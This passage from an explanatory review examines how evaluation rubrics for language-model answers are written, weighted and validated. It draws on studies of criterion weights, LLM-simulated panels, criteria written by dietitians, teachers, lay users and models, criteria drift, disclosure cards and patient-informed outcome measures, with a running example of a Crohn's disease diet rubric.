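Merging can also hide an irrelevant criterion. If the developer merged the criterion on headings (E) with the one on listing harmful foods (A), and the panel rated the result 3.6, the same as A alone, the mean would rise to 3.10 because E's low rating would no longer count. A rubric generator rewarded for average relevance would therefore learn to write long, compound criteria. Aich and colleagues recommend always reporting the number of criteria with the average.

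### Do the points go to the essential criteria?

A rubric can give its criteria the wrong weights even when every criterion is sound. Aich and colleagues measure this in three ways, all of which compare the weights with the panel's CVRs.

The first measure is the rank correlation between the weights and the CVRs, which is 1 if both put the criteria in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. The Crohn's rubric gives criteria A to E weights of 5, 5, 2, 4 and 4 points, and the invented panel of ten gave them CVRs of 1.0, 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 and −0.6. The correlation is about 0.46.

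Another is the share of points on core criteria, which the study defines as those with a CVR above zero. In the example these are A to D, with 16 of the 20 points, or 80%. The last is the share of the score that an otherwise perfect answer keeps after failing one core criterion $i$:

$$\text{score kept} = 1 - \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

An answer that fails C keeps 90% of the points, although nine of the ten panelists called C essential. The rank correlation of 0.46 looks fairly good, so it doesn't reveal this problem. The taxonomy includes a more extreme example, a rubric for a memo on whether to keep a software project frozen. The correct recommendation earns 1 point, while the filename, the headings and one reported figure earn 5 each. A memo with the wrong recommendation could therefore earn 15 of 16 points, or 94%.

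In the 60 human-written rubrics, core criteria had 83.5% of the weight on average, and an answer that failed one kept 95.0% of the score. The second figure is only weak evidence of a problem, because a long rubric will nearly always have a high one. In a rubric with 20 equally weighted criteria, for example, failing any one of them lowers the score by 5%. The developer has to ask whether some failures should lower the score far more than others.

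The researchers moved points from core criteria to the other criteria in 35 rubrics, at three levels of severity, without changing the text. Of the 17 original signals, only representativeness changed, because it is the only one whose formula uses the weights. A panel that reads criteria without seeing their points cannot detect bad weighting.

All three weight measures responded. At the mildest level, the average rank correlation fell from 0.19 to −0.52, and the core share fell from 72% to 47%. These changes were almost guaranteed, because the researchers used the panel's CVRs both to decide which criteria should lose points and to measure the result. The test therefore confirms that the formulas behave as intended, but it cannot show that they detect rubrics whose weights are really wrong.

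### Ten rubrics and a panel of one model

The study reports that 10 of the 48 existing rubrics it scored tended to give more weight to less essential criteria, because the rank correlation between weight and CVR was negative in those 10. The average correlation across all 48 was 0.195. The researchers could not score another 12 rubrics because the panel had given every criterion in them the same CVR.

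The paper describes these rubrics as scored by a "real" panel of five, but the panelists were GPT-5.5 personas. For each task, a model wrote five one-line profiles from the task description, and GPT-5.5 voted in each role. The profiles for the paramedic's report were an EMS medical director, a cardiac quality reviewer, an interventional cardiologist, a compliance officer and a documentation auditor. The result therefore shows that the people who set the weights sometimes disagreed with one language model about what was essential. Either side could be right, and the five votes are not independent because the same model cast them all.

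Chance could also account for the negative correlations. Deleting about half the criteria removed 7.3 per rubric on average, so a typical rubric had roughly 15. With 15 criteria, a rank correlation has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{14}$, or 0.27, from chance alone. If the true agreement were 0.195 in every rubric, about 11 of the 48 correlations (23%) would still be negative, close to the 10 that the study found.

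The core label is even weaker. With five panelists, a CVR above zero takes three votes, and panelists voting by coin toss would give a criterion at least that many half the time (16 of 32 outcomes). Lawshe's test would require all five votes. This weakness undermines the core share and the score kept, but it doesn't affect the count of 10, because the rank correlation doesn't use the cutoff. In the Crohn's example, the lenient cutoff makes the sample menu a core criterion. With the stricter cutoff for ten panelists, the core criteria are A, B and C, and the core share of the points drops from 80% to 60%.

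A negative correlation is still a reason to recheck a rubric, and it takes little effort to compute. But the study does not establish that a fifth of expert rubrics have inverted weights. Finding out would require a panel of people in the relevant professions.

### The case for not worrying about weights

There is an old argument that this attention to weights is mostly wasted. Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, considered predicting an outcome from several measurements. The best prediction multiplies each measurement by its own coefficient and adds the results. Wainer asked how much accuracy is lost by giving every measurement the same coefficient.

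Put all the variables on a common scale with a variance of 1, and suppose the $k$ measurements are uncorrelated. If the true coefficients are $\beta_1, \dots, \beta_k$ and the lazy forecaster uses 0.5 for all of them, the share of variance that goes unexplained as a result is

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} (\beta_i - 0.5)^2$$

If the true coefficients are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, each term averages 1/48, so the expected loss is $k/48$. (Wainer's paper gives $k/96$, but the calculation leaves out the density of the uniform distribution.) With three measurements, that is about 6% of the variance. Equal weights also have an advantage on new data because they cannot overfit the sample used to estimate the coefficients.

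*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) gives an example in which psychology graduate students' test scores, grades and college selectivity predicted the ratings that faculty at the University of Oregon later gave them. An equally weighted sum of the three correlated 0.48 with the ratings, while a sum with weights fitted by regression correlated 0.38 when checked on students not used for the fitting. The admissions committee's judgments correlated only 0.19, though that figure is based on just 23 students.

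Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing what to look at but bad at combining the information. In another study that Dawes describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Their overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived, but the features they had recorded did once a statistical model combined them. This is a good reason for a developer with limited time to look for missing criteria before adjusting points.

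Rubrics often break the conditions of this argument, however. Wainer requires the measurements to point in the same direction as the outcome and to be positively correlated with one another. The true coefficients in the theorem also differ by at most a factor of three, while the weights in *MBABench-2.0* differ by a factor of about 130. Dawes also requires a higher value on each measurement to be better regardless of the other values. Including a sample day's meals fails this condition, because it helps the woman if the meals are safe and harms her if they are not.

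The correlation between criteria matters most when the developer is comparing particular answers. If good answers tend to meet every criterion and bad ones only a few, almost any weights will rank them correctly. The tidy and plain answers have different strengths, so their ranking depends on the weights. Here are their scores with the original points, equal points, and each criterion's "essential" votes used as its points.

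| Points for A, B, C, D, E | Tidy answer | Plain answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 2, 4, 4 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 10, 9, 9, 6, 2 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

Changing the weights of the criteria can reverse the ranking of models whose scores differ only slightly. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) scored Korean essays on 16 criteria, grouped under content, organization and expression. Essays by all four language models outscored the students' essays under every weighting tried, but giving the three groups of criteria equal weight reversed the order of two of the models, Solar and Llama 3.1.

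Moderate weights cannot handle a failure that nothing should offset. If an answer tells the woman to stop her medication, the developer may want to fail it outright. A sum of points can do that only if the penalty is larger than everything else the answer could earn.

### Changing only the weights

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, tested the weights given to criteria in judges' rubrics. They used six benchmarks in which each question has two answers and a label for the better one. They varied only the weights, keeping the criteria and the judge's verdicts on them the same.

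Their method asks a language model which of two criteria matters more for the question, for every pair and in both orders, so that a preference for whichever comes first cancels out. A clear winner counts as $\alpha$ times as important as the loser, where $\alpha$ is a fixed number above 1. The comparisons fill a matrix $A$, and the weights $w$ are the solution of

$$A w = \lambda_{\max} w, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

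where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the matrix's largest eigenvalue. If the comparisons are perfectly consistent, the ratio of any two weights equals the entry for that pair. If they conflict too much, the model gets to reconsider them.

These weights picked the better answer more often than equal weights on all six benchmarks, by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points. This modest gain may be slightly overstated because Yang and colleagues chose $\alpha$ and the conflict threshold separately for each benchmark. When the model was asked to assign all the weights at once, the results ranged from 0.9 points worse to 0.8 points better than equal weights.

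Some of the gain probably comes from correcting for overlap between criteria. In one of the paper's examples, an answer beats a more informative one because three overlapping criteria all reward its single recommendation. An existing method that only reduces the weight of correlated criteria, regardless of their importance, improved on equal weights by 0.9 to 2.7 points.

The choice of $\alpha$ made little difference to average accuracy among values of at least 2, but it can still decide a close case. Suppose the model ranks the Crohn's criteria with A first, B and C tied for second, then D, then E. The tidy answer scores higher with $\alpha = 2$ (0.79 to 0.75), but the plain answer scores higher with $\alpha = 3$ (0.82 to 0.80). The developer would have no obvious reason to prefer either value of $\alpha$.

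Weights had larger effects in training. When Yang and colleagues used the scores as rewards for a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 16.7% to 19.1% with equal weights and to 23.5% with their weights. The difference was smaller for Qwen3-4B, which reached 43.7% with equal weights and 46.4% with theirs. They warn that in fields such as healthcare the model may lack the information to determine which criterion matters more, which is also a problem with simulated panelists.

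A seemingly opposite result comes from *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which compared equal weights with the official importance weights of a dataset called PointRubric. Across ten combinations of judge and scoring method, the official weights ranked groups of answers correctly less often than equal weights in four, equally often in two and more often in four. But the study defines the correct ranking by how many criteria each answer meets, counting every criterion the same, which puts weights that reflect importance at a disadvantage.

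Their analysis of where a criterion's influence comes from is more useful. They define a criterion's gain $\Delta_k$ as the judge's average score for answers that truly meet it, minus the average for answers that do not. The criterion's effective weight is then

$$w_k \, \Delta_k$$

Suppose the judge passes 95% of answers that have headings and 5% of those that do not. The gain for E is then 0.90. C is harder to judge, because an answer may discuss medication without asking what the woman takes. If the judge passes 80% of answers that ask and 40% of those that do not, the gain for C is 0.40. The effective weights are 4 × 0.90 = 3.6 for headings and 2 × 0.40 = 0.8 for the question, so headings count 4.5 times as much as the question instead of the intended two times. When Mistral-7B, a small model, was the judge, the gain for yes-or-no verdicts averaged 0.71 but varied widely between criteria.

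Fan and colleagues used the true labels to rescale the judge's scores so that every criterion had the same gain, and the rankings got worse in most of the cases they report. With raw scores on PointRubric, the share of groups in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. Dividing a criterion's scores by a small gain also magnifies the judge's errors on that criterion. Rewriting C to make it easier to judge would be better than giving it more points.

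### Structure, reliability and fit to preferences

Other researchers assess rubrics without panels or planted defects. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, examines the structure, reliability and fit to human preferences of general rubrics meant for many different prompts. Most of these rubrics were derived from data on which of two answers people preferred. To check structure, three language models decide whether each criterion covers a single behavior, avoids contradicting itself, can be judged from the prompt and answer, describes good and bad answers concretely, and has clear limits. Reliability includes agreement between judges, consistency across repeated runs, and stability when someone rewords the criterion. Fit to preferences is mainly how often a judge using the rubric picks the answer that people preferred.

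The table gives averages over four datasets. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when judges agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance.

| Source of the rubric | Criteria | Structure (of 5) | Agreement | Matches people's preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse CAI | 2.8 | 3.44 | 0.56 | 67.5% |
| AgentEval | 4.0 | 3.38 | 0.58 | 68.2% |
| CritiQ | 5.8 | 4.40 | 0.36 | 68.1% |
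| Auto-Rubric | 20.0 | 3.94 | 0.32 | 68.7% |
| AutoRule | 26.2 | 2.12 | 0.51 | 68.2% |
| PReMISE, first version | 20.0 | 4.21 | 0.53 | 65.0% |
| PReMISE, selected for preferences | 20.0 | 3.83 | 0.50 | 68.6% |

No rubric source does best on every measure. Auto-Rubric matches preferences most often but has the lowest agreement between judges. Keeping only the PReMISE criteria that favored the preferred answer raised the match with preferences by 3.6 points but lowered the structure score. Roy and colleagues also found in an adversarial test that answers can score highly on a criterion while defeating its purpose.

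The last column is the most informative about content validity. Rubrics with fewer than 3 criteria and rubrics with more than 26 match people's preferences almost equally well, so a good match is very weak evidence of how much a rubric covers. Auto-Rubric had the highest match overall, even though in one dataset only 3% of its criteria, less than one out of 20, applied to a typical prompt.

The structure checks do not test for omissions either, because each check covers one criterion at a time. Roy and colleagues do measure how many independent qualities a rubric's scores reflect, and the 20 criteria in the first PReMISE rubric behaved like about 15 independent ones. This measure would expose a rubric whose 20 criteria all cover the same quality, but not one that leaves something out.

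Criteria derived from preferences are also limited to what people noticed and liked in the answers they compared. Roy and colleagues exclude rubrics for goals that should override preferences, such as minimum standards of safety. The Crohn's rubric is one of these, because people may well prefer a tidy answer that omits the warning about undernourishment.

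## Criteria written by experts, developers, users and models

What a rubric covers depends on who wrote it. A gastroenterologist, a chatbot's developer and a person with Crohn's disease would probably write different criteria for the same answer. But language models now generate most rubrics, according to the survey by Chen and colleagues.

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) had dietitians, mathematics teachers, lay users and language models write criteria for the same questions. In one question, which is very close to the invented example, a 25-year-old woman with Crohn's disease and frequent flare-ups asks which foods to eat more of and which to avoid.

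### Dietitians, teachers, lay users and models

The study used three questions about nutrition and three about algebra. The other two nutrition questions, besides the Crohn's one, were about a sugary cereal for someone managing their blood sugar and diets for a 230-pound man who wanted to lose weight and gain muscle. The algebra questions asked for a hint, feedback on a wrong solution, and an explanation of the quadratic formula.

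Each field had five experts (registered dietitians or licensed mathematics teachers) and five lay users who had previously received professional dietary advice or help from a tutor or teaching assistant. They read each question and spent about ten minutes writing criteria for a good answer. Then they read three answers, from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and spent about fifteen minutes revising their criteria and adding new ones. Five language models went through the same two steps.

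The table gives the average number of criteria per author over the three nutrition questions, before and after reading the answers. The "after" figures count both new and revised criteria, and the bottom row adds up the published averages.

| Subject of the criteria | Dietitians, before / after | Lay users, before / after | Models, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking follow-up questions | 2.6 / 0.6 | 0 / 0.4 | 0 / 0 |
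| Diet safety | 1.2 / 2.0 | 0 / 0 | 1.2 / 0.2 |
| Seeing a medical professional | 0.4 / 1.4 | 0.4 / 0.2 | 1.6 / 1.4 |
| Being understandable | 0 / 4.2 | 0.6 / 1.8 | 1.2 / 0.4 |
| Visual formatting | 0 / 1.4 | 1.8 / 1.6 | 0.4 / 0.2 |
| Facts about food and diet | 5.0 / 4.2 | 5.4 / 2.4 | 10.0 / 6.4 |
| All 17 subjects | 22.4 / 25.6 | 19.2 / 14.0 | 27.2 / 23.4 |

The difference in criteria about follow-up questions is probably the most important. Dietitians wanted the chatbot to find out about a person's dietary history, state of mind and preferences, but no model wrote a criterion requiring that, even after reading the answers. In algebra, before reading the answers, teachers wrote an average of 0.8 criteria on asking the student questions, lay users wrote 0.6 and models wrote none. A model writing the Crohn's rubric might therefore leave out criterion C, which requires the answer to ask about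 symptoms and medication.

Lay users wrote no criteria about diet safety. The models and dietitians at first wrote equal amounts about it, but after reading the answers, the dietitians wrote ten times as much as the models. For example, one answer recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling to a man who wanted to lose weight, and a dietitian added a criterion ruling out both.

Szymanski and colleagues conclude that lay users emphasize clarity and layout more than experts do. In nutrition, the two groups differed mostly in when they wrote such criteria. Counting criteria written before and after reading the answers, dietitians averaged 5.6 on clarity and formatting and lay users 5.8, though these were a larger share of the lay users' shorter lists. The dietitians wrote all of theirs after reading the answers. The conclusion has stronger support in algebra, where lay users wrote twice as many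 such criteria as teachers (4.4 against 2.2).

The criteria also differed in how specific they were. For the Crohn's question, one lay user wanted a basic definition of the disease and its effects. One model's criterion required clear, actionable advice "tailored to a 25-year-old woman with Crohn's disease", which repeats the question and leaves the judge to work out what good advice would be. A dietitian wanted the answer to set a daily fluid target in ounces equal to half the woman's weight in pounds, so a woman of 150 pounds would aim for 75 ounces, or about 2.2 liters. A judge could easily apply that criterion even if it were wrong. No other dietitian reviewed it in the study, and an answer with a different but equally sound target would fail.

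### When the criteria contradict each other

Some of the criteria were incompatible. After reading the answers to one nutrition question, a model wrote a criterion requiring an explanation of how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, a measure of how quickly a food raises blood sugar. A dietitian wrote, "Don't provide the term glycemic index." For the algebra hint, a model's criterion called for a step-by-step breakdown of what to do next, while a teacher wanted the answer to give one step and wait until the student had done it.

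If a developer combined these lists, no answer could fully satisfy the resulting rubric. The teacher's criterion looks better here, because the student had asked for hints without the answer. It is harder to decide whether an answer should mention the glycemic index, because the term could confuse some readers and help others. The developer would need to know who the answer is for.

### How far the study can be trusted

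Each group had five authors, so an average of 1.2 criteria on diet safety could mean that one dietitian wrote six and the other four wrote none. The lay users may also not have been typical. Four of the five in nutrition had degrees, and so did all five in algebra, where the questions were supposed to come from high school students.

The comparison may also be unfair to the models. Interviewers asked the people questions such as what specific type of information an answer should include. The models got a short instruction to write statements that a judge could mark true or false, and were not asked to reason first or take on an expert's role. Szymanski and colleagues ran the models in August 2024, and current models are much stronger.

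Szymanski and colleagues did not give the criteria to a judge, so their study shows what each group wrote but not whose rubric would produce better verdicts. They acknowledge this, and that they have not tested the workflow they recommend. In that workflow, experts write criteria before anyone reads answers, and models add basic checks that an answer does what the question asked. Lay users contribute later, during usability testing, and experts also review the answers if the budget allows.

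Consulting lay users only at the end seems like a mistake. In nutrition, they wrote more criteria before reading the answers than after, and some of their concerns, such as whether the recommended food was affordable, were not about layout. In algebra, the number of their criteria asking for examples fell from 2.0 to 0.2 once they had read the answers. A developer who consulted them only then might never learn that they had wanted examples.

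### Developers and criteria drift

The term "criteria drift" comes from a study of developers, *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024). The study presents EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's output. GPT-4 suggests criteria, which the developer can edit, and turns each one into either code or instructions for a judge. Meanwhile the developer marks sample outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that best match those marks.

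Nine people from industry, including software engineers, machine-learning scientists and startup executives, used suggested criteria to check how well GPT-3.5 Turbo picked out well-known people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. Eight were pleasantly surprised by how well the suggestions matched what they wanted. The ninth got some that made no sense for the task, such as checking how fast the model responded, which nobody can tell from the text.

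Five of the nine changed their criteria as they graded. They added criteria when they came across new kinds of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them at first failed any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often that happened, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns.

Grading also showed that people meant different things by the same criterion. Everyone had a criterion against hashtags, but when a tweet contained "#Nike", one developer wanted Nike left out of the output, while another wanted it listed without the hash sign. EvalGen gave both the same check, which only searched for the sign. The first developer had worked out what the criterion meant only after grading several outputs.

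The study provides little evidence of what developers would write on their own, because all nine used GPT-4's suggestions. They typically deleted a few and added one or two. They also had at most 40 minutes and worked on a task that Shankar and colleagues had chosen.

A separate experiment in the same paper compared EvalGen with SPADE, a system that chooses criteria without human help. On descriptions of Amazon products, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad outputs and SPADE's nine caught 49%, with the same rate of false alarms. On summaries of medical calls, both caught a third of the bad outputs. But the research team chose EvalGen's criteria, and two of its members had decided which outputs were bad, so it isn't surprising that the criteria fitted the grades.

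Very little evidence shows how developers' criteria compare with anyone else's. The EvalGen study included no outside experts or lay users, and the nutrition and algebra study included no developers. No study seems to have had all of these groups write criteria for the same question. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that developers focus on technical aspects and may not know what is appropriate in a specialist field, which is plausible but not tested in their study.

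### Does reading answers improve a rubric?

Reading answers can expose real gaps in a rubric. The dietitian who ruled out carb cycling may never have thought of it without seeing a chatbot recommend it. Shankar and colleagues compare criteria drift to the way teachers often update their marking schemes as they find common mistakes in students' work. They doubt that the drift would stop with more time, because people were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw, and new outputs would prompt new changes.

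Adapting criteria to the model's answers is also risky. The developers who relaxed the proper-noun criterion may have realized that it was too strict, or they may have lowered the standard to what the model could do. If 20 answers about Crohn's disease all omit undernourishment, a developer who reads them may come to see a warning about it as optional.

People can also turn an incidental feature of an answer into a requirement. One answer in the nutrition study began by calling the product a poor choice, and a dietitian then required answers to give their verdict at the start. Another dietitian asked for a bulleted list of foods under the recommendations. These may be good ideas, but an answer without them could be just as safe.

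The models were especially prone to basing criteria on the answers they had read. After reading answers that solved an equation by multiplying both sides by 4, one model wrote a criterion requiring answers to identify that step. Szymanski and colleagues compare this to overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its training data, and warn that criteria copied from an answer can also make that answer's errors part of the standard.

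The selection rule in *Rubricon* creates a related risk. A model drafts five candidate rubrics, and the software picks the one whose criteria have the largest average gap between a stronger model's pass rate and a weaker model's. A requirement that both models always miss has a gap of zero, just like one that both always meet, so the rule gives no credit for a warning that neither model includes. Rubricon's separate check for missing requirements could restore the warning, but only if it covers such warnings.

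Neither study of drift had a control group that spent the extra time thinking about the question without reading answers. Some of the later criteria might have come from thinking longer, so it is hard to say how much the answers helped or misled the participants.

The developer can get most of the benefit by saving the criteria written before reading any answers, then checking each later change against the definition of the construct. This check would allow an added criterion that requires a warning about undernourishment but not one that requires bullet points. Reading answers from several models and from a clinician also helps, since they are less likely to all leave out the same thing.

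### Two oncologists, two rubrics

Experts in the same specialty also write different rubrics. For *PanCanBench*, Zhao, Damle and colleagues (2026) collected 282 questions that patients and caregivers had sent to a pancreatic cancer helpline. Two oncology fellows (doctors training to be cancer specialists) independently wrote a rubric for each question. A language model merged the criteria that meant the same thing and kept the others, and a third fellow decided which to include and how many points each was worth. The finished rubrics contain 3,130 criteria in total.

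In a published example about treatment, both fellows wanted the answer to say that treatment depends on the cancer's stage and to mention surgery, chemotherapy and radiation. Only fellow A wanted it to explain whether a tumor can be surgically removed and to name the main chemotherapy regimens, while only fellow B wanted it to say that treatment depends on the cancer's location.

They also disagreed about weights. Fellow A made every criterion worth 10 points, while fellow B gave the four shared requirements 5, 3, 3 and 2. Dividing each score by the points available removes the difference in scale, but fellow B still gave the stage of the cancer more than twice as much weight as radiation, while fellow A weighted them equally.

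The merging step could distort the weights further. The language model had instructions to split any criterion that contained several requirements and to give each part the original points. Fellow A's 10-point criterion on surgery therefore became two criteria worth 10 points each. The third fellow could correct this if they noticed it.

Zhao and colleagues do not report how often the fellows agreed across all the questions, so one example can't show how large the problem is. They report a kappa of 0.518 between two fellows, but that measures agreement on whether answers met the finished criteria, not on which criteria to write. If anything, the setup should have made the rubrics more alike, since both rubric writers had the same guidelines and the same four model answers.

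The mathematics teachers also disagreed about how much an explanation of the quadratic formula should say about the discriminant, the part of the formula that shows how many real solutions there are. One wanted the explanation to leave out what the discriminant does, while another wanted it to cover the discriminant's implications. Both are defensible ways to teach a beginner, and adding more teachers to the panel would not necessarily resolve the disagreement.

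Expert rubrics also have gaps that more experts would not easily fill, because nobody can list every false statement a chatbot might make. One small model described the chemotherapy drug Abraxane as a targeted therapy, a mistake that a rubric's author is unlikely to foresee. Zhao and colleagues therefore checked the factual claims in each answer separately. OpenAI's o3 had the highest average rubric score of 22 models, 82.3%, but made factual errors more often than the company's other models.

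The weights can also be questionable. The guidelines for the fellows include a sample rubric for the question "Does eating vegan stall cancer progression?" It gives 10 of its 45 points for describing studies of plant-based diets in other cancers. Mentioning that patients often need a lot of protein and calories during treatment earns 3, although a patient considering a restrictive diet may need that information more.

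### What models write

Models are fairly good at writing general criteria. In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) had five models write criteria for four datasets that already had human ones: chatbot answers, casual dialogue, news summaries and biomedical summaries. The models usually wrote five to eight criteria. Siro and colleagues then removed duplicates and counted how many of the rest matched a human criterion.

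When the models saw only a description of the task, the average match was 91% for dialogue, 87% for chatbot answers, 73% for biomedical summaries and 61% for news summaries. The paper calls biomedical summaries the weakest area, but news summaries scored lower in its table. Small differences mean little because each list has only about six criteria, so one criterion can move a model's result by 17 percentage points or more.

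These percentages measure precision, so they do not show how much of the human list the models missed. Many of the criteria are also broad qualities such as coherence and relevance, which almost anyone would list. Matching them is much easier than coming up with a specific criterion such as undernourishment in Crohn's disease.

Two models can also understand the same criterion differently. When several models scored dialogue with criteria written by Llama 3.3, their agreement ranged from 0.73 to 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement. On biomedical summaries, it was below 0.2 for every criterion, including accuracy. Chen and colleagues cite this study as evidence that a rubric should not be generated once and applied with every model. The biomedical results support that, but the dialogue results suggest that some rubrics transfer well.

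The gap between models and people is wider for rubrics written for a single question. In *RubricRAG*, Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, wrote rubrics for HealthBench conversations. It missed 56.4% of the physicians' criteria, and 55.7% of its own had no counterpart in theirs, though that figure fell to 8.7% with a looser threshold for a match. Showing the model physicians' rubrics for similar questions reduced the share of criteria it missed to 41.2%, but also led it to repeat itself more.

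In one of the paper's examples, a woman in labor at a small rural health post with no surgery unit asks what to do if there are complications. The model's ten criteria cover the most important points, an urgent transfer and the warning signs that call for one. They leave out practical details that the physicians included, such as using private transport if it is safe, raising the hips if the umbilical cord slips out first, and massaging the uterus for heavy bleeding after the birth. The model even wrote a criterion against any home management of complications without professional care.

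The model also gave negative points to five criteria that describe good behavior, such as not downplaying the urgency. If a judge applied the rubric literally, an ideal answer would score zero, earning 17 points for what it included and losing 17 for what it avoided. This mistake was probably common. On a sample of 300 conversations, answers written by people averaged −0.035 under this kind of rubric, compared with 0.366 under the physicians' rubrics. A developer could find such errors by scoring a few answers known to be good.

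The physicians' rubric for the same question has problems too. It awards 7 points for saying that light pressure may help a prolonged labor and deducts 10 for advising light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions.

Newer models with more material to work from can do better, as the generated rubrics in DoGBench did. But the experiment by Skalnes and colleagues suggests that even Claude Opus 5 mostly wrote criteria that the answers already met. *RubricArmor* (2026) illustrates two ways generated rubrics let bad answers pass. A rubric may omit an essential criterion, so that a factual error goes unchecked, or word a criterion so loosely that a wrong answer meets it.

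Researchers have only recently begun to study model-written rubrics in some fields. Hong, Li and colleagues (2026) describe *Can LLMs Write Reliable Rubrics?* as the first systematic evaluation of generated rubrics for judging whether an AI agent has reproduced a scientific paper. Each paper needs its own rubric, and writing one takes experts a great deal of work, so there is a strong incentive to have a model do it. PanCanBench and *RubricBench* both examine the separate question of how much model-written rubrics change judges' verdicts.

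### Disclosing who wrote the criteria

A reader who sees only the finished rubric cannot tell whether a dietitian wrote it or a model did, or what the author had read beforehand. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, propose that anyone who uses a language model as a judge should answer 45 questions about the evaluation. Several concern the origin of the criteria:

- How did the evaluators select the criteria, and how did they validate them?
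- If the definitions depend on the task, did anyone validate them for this one?
- What do the criteria miss, and whose values do they embed?
- What is the background of the people running the evaluation?
- Did the criteria change after the evaluators tuned the judge, and how did they decide when to stop?

The question about background covers education and training, as well as nationality, race, gender and class where these could affect the results. Chehbouni and colleagues cite research in which people's backgrounds affected how they labeled hate speech and gang-related posts. They also advise evaluators to reuse criteria from earlier expert work where they can, and to test the judge on a small sample that includes difficult cases.

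For the Crohn's rubric, the developer might disclose that one person without medical training wrote criteria A to E from the question alone, that ten clinicians but no patients then rated them, and that none of the criteria covers undernourishment. This would take a few sentences and would help readers interpret the score of 0.90 more than reporting it to a second decimal place does.

The cards cover the background of the people who run the evaluation, but those people may not have written the criteria. None of the 45 questions explicitly covers whether a language model drafted the criteria, or whether the writers had read any answers first. A thorough reply to the question about selection would include both, but a developer could also reply "based on the literature" and leave them out. The paper also doesn't test whether filling in the cards leads to better rubrics. Even complete disclosure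 would not give a say to the people affected by the advice, so some projects ask communities to write the criteria themselves.

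## Criteria from the people affected

Health researchers already expect one another to ask patients what a questionnaire about their health should cover. Only patients can report their pain or tiredness, so researchers use questionnaires that patients fill in themselves, called patient-reported outcome measures. If nobody asks patients what to include, a trial can miss the effect that matters most to patients.

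Rheumatoid arthritis is the best-known case. In the early 1990s, rheumatologists agreed on a core set of outcomes for drug trials that included swollen joints, pain and disability but not fatigue. Counting swollen joints more carefully would not have revealed the omission. In 2002, OMERACT, an international group that works on outcome measures in rheumatology, invited patients to its conference, and the patients named fatigue as a major part of the disease that trials were not measuring. Four years later, the group recommended measuring fatigue whenever possible.

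### What health researchers ask patients

The most detailed rules come from COSMIN, an international project on choosing health measures. For *COSMIN methodology for evaluating the content validity of patient-reported outcome measures*, Terwee, Prinsen and colleagues (2018) surveyed 159 experts from 21 countries over four rounds and required 67% agreement for consensus. Their method splits content validity into relevance (every question belongs), comprehensiveness (nothing important is missing) and comprehensibility (patients understand the questions as intended). Patients judge all three, and professionals judge the first two.

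Patients contribute to a questionnaire twice. First, before drafting it, researchers hold concept-elicitation interviews, in which they ask patients open questions about living with the condition. They transcribe the answers, label each passage with the concern it expresses, and write the questionnaire from those labels. They keep interviewing until saturation, when new interviews raise no new concerns. The COSMIN panel decided against a minimum sample size, partly because members thought saturation mattered more.

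Once a draft exists, researchers hold cognitive interviews, in which patients explain what they think each question means and say what is missing. The panel wanted researchers to record and transcribe these interviews too. A study's overall rating is the lowest rating it gets on any standard, because a strength in one part of the method cannot make up for a weakness in another.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends establishing content validity before testing a questionnaire's other properties. Its latest guidance on selecting and developing such measures, *Patient-Focused Drug Development* (2025), is the third in a series of four. The first two cover how to collect the experiences of representative patients and how to identify what matters most to them, according to *Regulatory NewsBREAK*, a bulletin from AMCP, an American managed-care pharmacy association.

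Even here, the search for omissions is the weakest part. Only one of COSMIN's ten criteria for good content validity concerns comprehensiveness. *Content validity of measures in early numeracy in children*, a review that used the method, rated a measure sufficient on a criterion if at least 85% of the measure's items met that criterion. Like a panel's votes on a rubric, that percentage can't reveal a missing question. *A critical evaluation of the content validity of patient-reported outcome measures*, which reviewed questionnaires for children with cancer, found that studies investigated comprehensiveness less often than relevance or comprehensibility.

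Terwee and colleagues note that patients asked what is missing will typically name something, and researchers must then decide whether it is a key part of the construct, a variation on an existing item or part of another construct. Suppose the developer of the Crohn's rubric asks patients what a safe answer needs. One patient wants recipes the whole family would eat, which falls outside the definition of safety. Another describes eating almost nothing before work during a flare-up, which bears directly on undernourishment.

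The comparison with questionnaires is limited because patients are the best authorities on their own fatigue, whereas a rubric for dietary safety also covers facts that many of them don't know. They have more authority when a rubric is about how they want other people to see them.

### Canes, drums and racing boats

In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) asked three communities what makes a picture of an object culturally appropriate. The 27 participants were 10 blind or low-vision people in the United Kingdom, 9 people from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu and 8 from Kerala. For each community, the members of the research team who belonged to it chose two objects.

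| Object | Community | Some of the criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | Blind and low-vision, UK | Has white sections; no curved handle |
| Braille notetaker | Blind and low-vision, UK | Braille dots form valid cells; no laptop-style screen |
| Pallanguzhi, a board game | Tamil Nadu | At least five pits in each row; board of teakwood |
| Mridangam, a drum | Tamil Nadu | Black circular membrane on both heads; leather straps along the body |
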